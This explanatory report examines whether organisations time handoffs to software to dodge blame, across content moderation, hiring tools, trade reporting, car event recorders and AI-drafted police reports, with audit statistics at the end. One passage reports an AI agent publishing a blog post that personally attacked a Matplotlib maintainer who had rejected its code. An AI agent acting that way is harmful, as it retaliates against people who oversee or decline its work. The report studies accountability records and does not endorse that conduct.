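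The workers allege that TikTok aimed to stop a union, not to hide misconduct or blame software for moderation decisions, so a tribunal ruling for them would not establish the kind of timed handoff this topic concerns. The case is closer to a claimed handoff, because TikTok publicly attributes much of the moderators' replacement to AI. Chadfield said the jobs seemed to be going to a contractor in Lisbon. TikTok partly confirmed this kind of arrangement when it told a committee of British MPs that the new system would use "AI, third parties and specialist teams".

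Outsiders cannot tell how much of the work each of these now does. In November 2025, the MPs complained that TikTok had not shared the data or risk assessment behind its claim that the change would make users safer (Nation.Cymru, *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation*, 2025). TikTok said this was inaccurate and pointed to the moderation statistics it publishes every quarter.

In a letter to the committee's chair, TikTok (2026) gave some of those statistics. It removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, up from 153 million a year earlier. Among the videos it removed for misinformation, the share taken down before anyone had watched them rose from 80 to 93 per cent. That is an improvement in speed, but the figures don't show how many acceptable videos TikTok removed or how many harmful ones it missed. TikTok also noted that removals can change from quarter to quarter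 because of new tools, elections or wars, so nobody could identify the effect of the job cuts from these totals.

The cuts continued on July 1, 2026, when TikTok announced plans to eliminate 667 jobs in Ireland, mostly in trust and safety and equal to 40 per cent of its workforce there (Israel, 2026, *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*). The same month, the European Commission accused the company of failing to protect children. Cutting safety specialists while a regulator is investigating child safety seems a poor way to escape scrutiny, so the timing, if anything, suggests a motive of saving money. Meta said in March that over the next few years it would rely less on outside moderation contractors and more on AI, though RTÉ quotes it as saying that AI "doesn't replace human judgment".

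### What the EU's public database records

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send the European Commission a "statement of reasons" for every decision to restrict content, without undue delay. The Commission has published these statements in a searchable database since September 2023. Each one names the platform, gives the grounds for the decision, and indicates separately whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision.

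Separating detection from the decision to remove a video is useful because platforms' headline figures often don't. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 per cent of them "using automated detection technologies". Software may have only detected some of these videos, with a person then deciding whether to remove them, as happens in YouTube's normal system.

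The database depends on platforms reporting accurately and consistently. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the summary reports that the same eight platforms must also publish. It found problems with consistency, completeness and timeliness at every platform, even though the Commission had just introduced standard templates for the reports. Some platforms gave different information in the two sources because they compiled them differently.

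Earlier research found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their summaries but did not mark the corresponding decisions in the database as fully automated. Different definitions or careless reporting are likelier causes than concealment, because a platform that wanted to hide its use of software would be unlikely to announce it in a published report. Still, an investigator who relied only on the database would have concluded that people were involved in decisions that software made alone.

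Accurate declarations would not reveal a change of threshold either. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) checked the database's fields against ten questions about what a good record should preserve, and found no field that would let a reader reconstruct the decision. In the earlier example, the 300 extra posts would be recorded as automated decisions, like the first 100. An outsider would see automated removals quadruple, but a sudden flood of terrible posts could produce the same figures. The public statements cannot show which happened, because they leave out the posts to protect people's privacy.

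In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) used the database to check whether platforms' reported moderation changed around the European Parliament elections in June 2024. They studied 1.58 billion statements from eight platforms, covering March to October that year, and found no significant change.

This is some, but not strong, evidence against a large, temporary handoff to software at election time. TikTok said in its risk report that it had created new automated measures specifically for the elections, but the reported pattern did not change significantly. Either the measures affected few posts or the database is too coarse to show their effect. Tessa and colleagues also leave open whether the platforms changed nothing or the structure of the database masked what they did.

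Regulators can demand moderation data that users and researchers may never see. In February 2026 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, ordered Meta, TikTok and X to provide figures on removals, restricted posts and users' exposure to harmful content. The companies challenged the demands as disproportionate and lost in the High Court on October 30, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026). Ofcom also asked for the number of appeals by UK users, which could help it spot a burst of doubtful removals. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), the court said that Ofcom wanted the information for its own purposes and might not be legally able to publish it.

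## Do employers use hiring software to avoid responsibility?

An employer accused of bias may gain from saying that its hiring software rejected the applicant, but where a law covers only automated decisions, it may gain from saying that a recruiter did. Both can be partly true, because the software usually does only part of the work. Some employers in New York seem to have withheld audits of their software, but it is much harder to prove the separate claim that employers switch software on for contested decisions.

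### Who rejects an applicant?

Suppose an insurer advertises a job and receives 400 applications. Software scores each one from 0 to 100, and a recruiter opens only the 60 that score at least 70. The recruiter picks ten people to interview, and the system emails a rejection to the other 390, including 340 whose applications nobody at the insurer has looked at.

| Stage | "The software decided" | "A person decided" |
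|---|---|---|
| Job criteria | The software applied them to each applicant | A manager wrote them |
| Ranking | The software produced the scores | Someone chose the software and switched it on |
| Cut-off | Applicants below 70 failed on the software's score | A recruiter chose 70 |
| Human review | The recruiter saw only what the software had passed | The recruiter chose the ten |
| Rejection | The system sent the emails | A recruiter told it to |

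Every statement in the table is true, so the insurer can pick whichever suits it. The most accurate answer also differs between applicants. Someone who scored 65 was rejected because of the software's score and the recruiter's cut-off, while someone who scored 75 was rejected because of the recruiter's judgment, though both may get the same email.

The cut-off works like a platform's confidence threshold. If the recruiter raises it to 80 and the number of remaining applications falls from 60 to 25, another 35 people lose the chance to have a human read their application.

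### The case against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening software and got none of them. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organizations. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, so the plaintiffs question whether a person reviewed the applications, as the radio station Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A fast rejection suggests that nobody read the application closely, but it doesn't show that AI scored it, because an employer can also set a simple filter, such as one that rejects everyone who says they lack a required licence.

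Mobley sued Workday in February 2023 instead of the employers, so his lawyers had to explain why a software vendor should be liable for its customers' rejections. They argued that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, dismissed the first version of the complaint but let Mobley revise it.

In 2024 Lin found it plausible that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. She rejected the claim that Workday was an "employment agency" because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The National Law Review quotes her as writing that an artificial distinction between software and human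 decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Blaming the software is a weak defense against these claims because they concern the effect of the practice, though it is a reasonable reply to an accusation of intent, since perhaps nobody wanted the result. California also now bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm on its own.

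Lin's rulings have also begun to divide responsibility between vendor and employer. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that the agency theory covers what Workday's AI does, but not screening on criteria the employer chose. In the insurer's case, the vendor might be responsible for the ranking, but the insurer would be responsible for a rule requiring two years' recent experience.

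In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed. Workday had argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable too, but Lin held that an agent is directly liable for its own part in discrimination, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. That makes it harder for a vendor to avoid liability by blaming the employer. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software can detect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, and screen people out because of them. Workday says its tools look only at job qualifications and make no hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

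### The dispute in late 2026

The age claim has gone furthest. In May 2025 Lin let it proceed as a nationwide collective, which applicants aged 40 and over can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at that stage. More than 15,000 people have since joined. The claim could still fail, because two federal appeals courts have held that the disparate-impact rule in the federal age law does not protect job applicants. Their rulings do not bind Lin, and HR Dive reports that she rejected Workday's argument that a Supreme Court decision had undermined an earlier California ruling in the applicants' favour.

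On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for their discrimination claims. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked her to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

In its filings, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age claim.

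Workday adds that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants would be rejected or hear nothing with or without AI. The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting system in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, which is about one offer for every 13 applications. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded at each group of employers. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages.

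Employers own much of the missing information. Strydom reports that Lin refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data because the customers own it and keep it in password-protected accounts that Workday is not free to access. The applicants must therefore show what the software did to them while companies that are not defendants hold many of the records. Nothing suggests that Workday or its customers arranged this to avoid blame, since a business has good reasons to keep applicants' details from a supplier. But the arrangement would help an employer that did want to use a vendor to avoid responsibility.

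### An age limit written into the software

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against job discrimination, brought a simpler case against iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

If the EEOC was right, people chose the age limit and the software only applied it. The software rejected applicants in the same sense that Barclays' system rejected unprofitable trades, and blaming the software would not have explained the rejections. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of New York's hiring law by Wright and colleagues, notes that this was not a typical disparate-impact case, because the system automatically screened out all older applicants.

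*Pramana* (2026), a paper on checking the claims of software agents, treats the case as establishing that existing discrimination law applies to AI hiring tools. The case can't establish that, because it was settled without a court ruling on the question. Lin's 2024 decision is better support, though it only allowed Mobley's claims to go ahead.

A typed age limit is also unusually good evidence of what an employer wanted. In the die-roll experiments, people cheated more when they could train a machine on examples than when they had to write out each rule. An employer that wanted younger staff might prefer software trained on data about its current employees, because nobody would have to write down an age. The plaintiffs in Mobley's case allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' current workforces, which could reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this, and the allegation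 is about the software's effect, not a plan to hide anything.

### When it pays to say that a person decided

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, gives employers a reason to play down their software. An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and race, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

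The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The rules that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, say that a tool does this in three situations:

- The employer relies on the tool's output alone.
- The employer gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
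- The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached another way, including by a person.

Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40 per cent, and an interview and a written test 30 per cent each. The law covers the tool because the score has more weight than either of the other criteria. If the employer changes the weights to 33 per cent for the score, 34 for the interview and 33 for the test, the tool may fall outside the law, although the software is the same and most candidates would get the same result.

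The insurer with 400 applicants would have more trouble escaping the law, because it rejects 340 of them on the score alone, whatever its recruiter does with the other 60. But employers largely judge for themselves whether the law applies, and outsiders can't check without seeing the cut-off.

### Why so few employers published audits

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the required documents. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a keen job seeker might. The researchers confirmed audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

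The researchers warn against concluding that most of the others were breaking the law. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, or might give the score too little weight for the law to apply. It might also be waiting for an auditor, or have put the report where the students could not find it. The notices are even harder to count, because employers may send them by post or email and the students did not apply for any jobs. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the rest are breaking the law.

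The employers' replies fit either reading. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some may have been right, while others may have described their hiring in whatever way kept them outside the law. Several employers published statements that they did not use such tools or did not rely on them alone. Those that did not rely on a tool alone may still be covered, because the law also applies to a tool that outweighs every other criterion.

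One employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs based in New York City, to comply with the law. This resembles what the lender does by removing the software during inspection week, except that the employer acted openly and legally.

There are stronger signs that some employers withheld audits. Auditors compare how often software advances different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. US regulators use 0.8 as a rule of thumb and may look more closely at anything lower. In the published audits, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8. Several also said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

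Wright and colleagues suggest that employers may leave audits unpublished to avoid lawsuits. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant or the EEOC sue. The maximum daily fines for one violation add up to $547,500 over a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. The researchers also found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

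If the auditors' accounts are accurate, some employers broke the law by hiding the results of a tool it covered. The accounts come from interviews and name no employer, so they cannot show how common this was. They also describe employers hiding what the software does, which is different from using it as a scapegoat.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found more audits than earlier research had. Hundreds of hours of searching turned up 116, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report says more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap does not show how many companies broke the law either, because much of this software may fall outside the law and some of the companies may not hire in New York City. The researchers also found that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address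 as the old one, so anyone who had not saved the earlier results could no longer see them there.

### The city's weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, DLA Piper reports. The department missed things, but potential problems are not proven violations.

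The city relied on complaints, but applicants rarely know whether software scored them, which suits employers that want to stay unnoticed. Applicants who did suspect it had trouble complaining. When the auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75 per cent never reached the right department.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. The interviews may be the most useful change, because whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight recruiters give it. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still presented the audit as a leading development in this area, alongside an Illinois law that took effect that January. The Illinois law requires notice and prohibits discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions, whereas New York's mainly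 requires employers to publish their results.

### What would show a switch for contested decisions

An employer could use software selectively, as the refund manager did. A recruiter might normally read every application that scores just below the cut-off, but let the software reject people who had previously accused the company of bias. To detect this, an investigator would need each applicant's score, the cut-off in force that day, and a record of whether anyone opened the application before the rejection. The investigator would also need to know who changed any settings, and when.

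The fairest test would compare applicants with similar scores for the same job in the same week. If the recruiter read most borderline applications but almost none from people who had complained before, the difference would be suspicious, though it could have an innocent explanation. The company might have left those applicants to the software because it sincerely thought a recruiter would hold a grudge against them.

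Neither Wright and colleagues nor Gerchick and colleagues collected data of this kind, because they worked from documents published by employers, vendors and auditors. A bias audit shows how different groups fared overall, but not when a recruiter chose to let the software decide. Even full compliance with Local Law 144 would therefore not reveal this sort of timed handoff.

The Workday case may come closer to answering this question. Workday was able to tell the court which employers had enabled the disputed features, so some record of those settings exists. If it includes dates, the plaintiffs could check whether any employer turned a feature on just before an unpopular round of hiring or off when a complaint arrived. They would still need the employers' own records to find out whether a person had read a particular application.

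## What records show who was in control?

Exchanges, financial regulators and carmakers already have records of whether a person or a machine acted. Some of these records are detailed enough to expose a false claim about who was in control. But often the firm under scrutiny decides whether an action is recorded as human or automated, or the record allows only one answer when a person and a machine shared the decision.

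### What a useful record contains

Suppose a customer disputes one of the refund manager's twenty hard cases. A good control record would let an investigator answer seven questions.

| Question | Entry for the disputed claim |
|---|---|
| Who or what proposed the decision? | The software recommended a refusal |
| Who or what decided? | The software, without human review |
| Who or what carried it out? | The software sent the letter at 10:42 |
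| Who could have overridden it? | The manager, until 10:42 |
| Which instruction and settings applied? | "Refuse if the score is below 60", set by head office in March |
| When did control change? | The manager passed the claim to the software at 10:40 |
| What reason did the operator give? | "Complex case" |

The proposal and the decision need separate entries because a person may approve a recommendation without reading it. If the manager had clicked "accept" two seconds after the software recommended a refusal, a single entry would name only the manager. The settings also need to be recorded because head office could raise the cutoff score from 60 to 80, much as a platform can change its confidence threshold.

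The operator writes the stated reason for each switch, so it is the least reliable entry. It is still useful because it commits the operator to an explanation before anyone complains. If the manager writes "complex case" twenty times and the claims turn out to be simple ones from angry customers, those false statements are better evidence of motive than the switching times.

### Futures orders marked manual or automated

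Since June 2011, CME Group, which runs four US futures exchanges, has required each electronic order to be marked as manual or automated. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) also requires an operator ID on every order. An order is manual if a person enters it directly and all of it goes to the exchange at once. It is automated if a computer generated it or if software manages how it is sent.

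A trader might decide to buy 500 contracts and type the order into a program that sends it to the exchange in fifty pieces over an hour. All fifty pieces are marked as automated, although the trader chose what to buy and how much. The mark describes only the last step before the exchange, so a trade marked as automated may still have been a person's decision.

CME Group better handles traders who switch between typing orders and letting software generate them, by requiring them to mark each order correctly as manual or automated. A team that runs an automated system can share an operator ID, but only for automated orders. A team member who types an order must use their own ID, so the rules don't let anyone attribute a typed order to the team's system. Firms must keep the records for at least five years, with times accurate to the millisecond or better, and the person entering an order must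 not be able to change its times.

The trading firm supplies the mark itself, much as platforms do in the EU's moderation database. CME Group expects the clearing firm, which guarantees the client's access to the exchange, to "verify with the client" that the marks are right. This could mean little more than asking a paying customer. The precise times are a better check on crude lies, since nobody can react by hand to a price change in five milliseconds.

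A rival exchange, ICE Futures U.S., has required a similar mark since October 2022, but it does not reject orders that lack one. ICE's *Tag 1028 (“Manual Order Indicator”) Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) warns that such orders may lead to a regulatory review and enforcement. Orders from ICE's own website or mobile app automatically get the manual mark, so orders from a program that clicked the website's buttons would presumably get it too.

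Both exchanges label orders as automated or manual, but they don't record when a trader turns an algorithm on or off. If a trader's orders change from automated to manual at 2:15, an investigator can infer that control changed at about that time. But if the trader turns the algorithm off and then sends no orders, the records show the same gap as they would if the algorithm were still running and its conditions for buying weren't met.

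### Naming the person or algorithm behind a trade

EU rules require investment firms to report their transactions to a regulator, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) sets out what each report contains. Field 57 records the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell. Firms fill it in only when they trade for themselves or have a client's authority to choose investments. Field 59 records the person or algorithm that determined how to execute the trade, for example by choosing the exchange.

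If a fund manager decides to buy the 500 contracts and an algorithm works out where to send the orders, the manager's ID goes in field 57 and the algorithm's code in field 59. The report therefore records the human decision, which the American mark omits. The firm must give each algorithm its own code, use it consistently and never reassign it, so a regulator can find every trade a suspect algorithm handled. The fields do not show who switched the algorithm on or what settings it used.

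Field 59 has room for only one name. If a person and an algorithm were both involved, the firm decides which of them was "primarily responsible", using criteria it has set in advance. Setting the criteria in advance should stop a firm from naming a person for its good trades and the algorithm for its bad ones, but the firm can still choose a criterion that always selects the algorithm.

Firms must also regularly compare their reports with their own trading records. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but it wouldn't detect a false name that a firm had deliberately put in both.

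The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, explains in *Transaction reporting* (2020) what a firm must report when it trades through a second firm's algorithm. The first firm must name its own person or algorithm "primarily responsible for using" the rented one. The second firm names the rented algorithm in its own report. But if the second firm has no duty to report, the first firm's report stays the same, so it seems that no report would identify the rented algorithm.

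### The recorder in a self-driving car

The most complete record of handoffs comes from cars. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant supervision, on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and separate opposing traffic with a barrier. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Every car with such a system must have a recorder, and the driver cannot turn the system on unless the recorder is working.

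The recorder stores each activation and deactivation, each request for the driver to take over, the start and end of emergency manoeuvres, and any collision the car detects. For a deactivation, it also stores whether the driver used the off switch or overrode the steering, accelerator or brakes. For a takeover request, it stores the reason, such as a system failure, an unfastened seat belt or an unexpected event. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version in use at the time.

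In a hypothetical crash, the record might contain three entries.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:20:05 | The system asks the driver to take over because of an unplanned event |
| 14:20:12 | The driver overrides the steering and the system switches off |
| 14:20:13 | The car detects a collision |

A record of only the last controller would name the driver, as the warehouse firm's record named its remote supervisor. These three entries show that the driver had been in control for about a second, and that the system had requested help seven seconds before that. The system must keep driving while it waits for a response, and if none comes, it can normally begin to stop the car only after ten seconds. The full record therefore lets an investigator ask whether the system should have recognised the danger sooner.

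The recorder's clock may be wrong by up to a second in either direction. An error that large matters because Autopilot can switch off less than a second before impact, as NHTSA found. The regulation partly solves this by requiring the recorder to preserve the order of entries that share a timestamp, so an investigator would know whether the system switched off before or after the collision, though not by how many milliseconds.

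When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A footnote to the regulation mentions a capacity of 2,500 entries, roughly six months of driving. Countries may require investigators' downloads to omit the date and time of day and give only the interval between each entry and the crash. This protects the driver's privacy, but an investigator checking whether the driver switched the system on just after leaving a bar would need another source for the time.

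TRL, a British transport research company, says such data help to determine who was responsible for operating the car at the time of an incident. A UN working party agreed in 2022 that the data could be used to settle liability but that this was not their primary purpose, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. The recorder's "reasons" are events that triggered a switch in control, so they can show that a driver pressed the off button but not whether the driver hoped to take or avoid the blame.

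The regulation would not have covered the Katy crash, because the Tesla had only driver assistance and the United States is not a party. A similar recorder would have been useful there, since it stores an accelerator override separately from a deactivation.

A proposal to amend the UN's rules on crash recorders, GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160*, would preserve the warnings that a driver-assistance system gave in the four minutes before a collision. These records would routinely show whether the system had let its driver stop paying attention well before the danger appeared, which was NHTSA's main worry about Autopilot.

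### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will extend record-keeping to many other systems, including hiring software. Systems for uses the law treats as "high-risk" must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute notes that the firm using the system must also keep logs for at least six months.

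These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU passed an amending law to postpone them, which came into force on July 27 (Cooley, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems the Act lists by use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. As of that update, only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had appeared.

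The Act also leaves open much of what the logs must contain. Article 12 requires enough logging to make a system traceable and to help identify risks. It expressly requires logs to show when each use started and ended, and who checked the results, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. A hiring system's log could meet the general requirement without showing whether a recruiter had opened an application or who had moved the cut-off.

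Even a firm that wants to explain its decisions may not have the evidence to do so. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies that connect to an outside AI service often log what they send and receive, but not the model version, the prompt, the thresholds or the later processing that shaped a particular result. Several suppliers may each hold part of the record. The applicants suing Workday have a similar difficulty with records that employers hold.

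Six months is also short for a discrimination dispute. Firms must normally preserve evidence once someone sues, but a rejected applicant may take more than six months to suspect that software was involved. The futures exchanges' five years would be a more useful minimum, although firms would have to keep applicants' personal data for much longer.

### Police reports with no first draft

Axon, which makes police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that writes a police report from the audio of an officer's recording. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that they have reviewed it and can then copy the text into the police department's records system. EFF, a US digital rights group, examined police records and Axon's manuals in 2025 and found that Draft One did not save the original draft, and that in departments using another company's records system, the text disappeared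 when the officer closed the window. The logs recorded that the officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words the AI had written.

An officer whose report falsely described a threatening gesture could therefore blame the AI, and nobody could check whether the AI had written it. Officers can face severe punishment for lying in a report, so the excuse would be useful. EFF gives no example of an officer using it.

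In a video of a roundtable discussion about Draft One, an Axon product manager said that the company did not store the original draft "by design" and that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police departments and prosecutors. EFF concludes that Axon designed the tool to prevent meaningful audits. The remark is good evidence that Axon wanted to spare its customers from having to hand over drafts, but not that it wanted to help officers escape blame for false reports. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) gives a more ordinary reason, which is to avoid storing reports outside a department's own records system.

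Departments could not always tell which reports Axon's Draft One had helped to write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from about four months because it required each one to include a line saying that the officer had used Draft One. Police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find theirs until Axon, which had a better record of the department's AI use than the department did, exported a list from its internal data.

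California addressed the missing drafts in SB 524, enacted in October 2025. Police there must disclose when AI has written all or part of a report, and keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final version. While SB 524 was still a bill, EFF warned that Draft One could not comply with it. Axon seems to have adapted, because the contents page of its May 2026 guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report".

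A saved draft may still not show who was responsible for a false sentence. Officers can now type or dictate extra details before Draft One writes the draft, which includes those details in reworded form. According to Axon's guide, the system does not store these notes. The audit trail shows only that the officer provided notes.

Suppose an officer falsely writes in the notes given to an AI that a suspect reached for a weapon. The AI includes this in its first draft of the report, the officer leaves it in, and the department keeps both the draft and the final report. A defence lawyer who compares them will find that the AI wrote the sentence. If the transcript of the recording doesn't mention a weapon, the lawyer would naturally conclude that the AI made it up. The draft would support the officer's false excuse unless the department had also kept the notes.

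Outsiders may not be able to make the comparison. EFF says California shields police records from public requests, so researchers there could struggle to find out how often officers correct the AI's mistakes.

### Agents whose operators nobody can identify

An investigator knows which organisation to ask when a case involves an exchange or a police department, but may not know when it involves an AI agent. An agent is a program that can pursue a goal online by itself, for example by writing code and publishing posts. In February 2026 an agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent's account then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh personally and accused him of prejudice against AI.

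Readers could not tell whether the agent had done this unprompted or a person had told it to. Shambaugh later reported that someone had come forward anonymously as the operator, described the agent as an experiment and denied ordering the attack. The operator's claim to have left the decision to the agent may well be true, since an agent told to defend its work could produce such a post without further instructions. By the same account, the operator had switched the agent between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing.

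Researchers have proposed ways to link AI agents to the people behind them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, with attached information that others could check before dealing with it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) would extend the login standards websites already use, so that an agent carries a digital credential showing which person authorised it and what it may do. A website could accept the credential without publishing the person's name, but keep enough information to trace them after a serious complaint.

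An operator planning misconduct would run an agent without a credential, so credentials help only if websites turn away agents that lack them. Futures exchanges can insist on an operator ID because a trader needs a clearing firm to gain access. But most websites let anyone open an account, and an agent that uses an ordinary browser can look much like a person. Requiring everyone to prove their identity would solve this problem, but it would also end anonymity for people with good reasons to want it.

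A credential could show whose agent published the attack in the Matplotlib post, but not whether that person had asked for it, which is the main question. To answer that, an investigator would need the agent's instructions and the messages its operator sent before the post appeared. When the agent runs on the operator's own computer, the operator can delete both.

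## How can oversight tell a timed handoff from an ordinary one?

A good control record gives the time of every switch, but an honest operator and an evasive one can produce the same record. An overseer can compare how often a machine takes over in sensitive periods with how often it does so at other times. This comparison helps the overseer decide whom to investigate, but it cannot establish why an operator handed over control.

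### Fix the sensitive periods before looking at the data

Suppose a city housing office decides 1,000 repair requests in a year, with staff deciding some and software the rest. Tenants suspect that the office lets the software refuse people when a refusal would embarrass the city's leaders, so an auditor investigates. Before seeing any figures on who decided what, the auditor should write down which weeks count as sensitive, such as those in the month before the local election.

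An auditor who looks at the figures first can pick a month when the software was used heavily and then find a reason to call that month sensitive, because there is nearly always a budget vote or a critical news story nearby. If a test wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent periods, an auditor who tests 20 independent innocent periods has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The period must also have looked sensitive to the operator at the time, so a scandal the office learned of in June cannot explain a switch in May.

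*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in investigations of nurses and doctors suspected of killing patients. Once investigators suspect a nurse, they may be more likely to classify a death as suspicious if that nurse was on duty, and the death then counts as evidence against the nurse. The paper recommends blinding, so that, for example, a toxicologist testing a sample does not know whether the suspect had access to the patient. In the housing case, whoever marks the sensitive weeks should not see the switching record.

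### Compare the software's share inside and outside

Outside the election month, the software decides 180 of 900 requests, or 20 per cent. In the election month, it decides 40 of 100, or 40 per cent. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor works out its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. The software decided 22 per cent of all 1,000 requests, so the standard error is

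√(0.22 × 0.78 × (1/900 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points.

The gap of 20 points is about 4.6 standard errors. If the decisions were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 200,000 tries. This is evidence only against chance, and the office could have many other innocent explanations for the gap.

### Adjust for case mix

The auditor next separates urgent requests from routine ones.

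| Period | Urgent requests decided by software | Routine requests decided by software | All requests decided by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the year | 108 of 180 (60%) | 72 of 720 (10%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Election month | 36 of 60 (60%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

The software takes 60 per cent of urgent requests and 10 per cent of routine ones all year round. Its overall share rose from 20 to 40 per cent in the month of the election because cold weather burst pipes and urgent requests rose from 20 to 60 per cent of the total. The gap disappears when urgent and routine requests are compared separately.

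If the election month had instead brought the usual mix of 20 urgent and 80 routine requests, the software should have decided about 20 of the 100. If it had still decided 40, the gap would have been more than five standard errors after the adjustment, and the office would have needed to explain it.

An operator can defeat this step by labelling awkward requests as urgent. To help catch this, the auditor can again use blinding, by asking outsiders to classify a sample of the requests without telling them when each arrived or who decided it.

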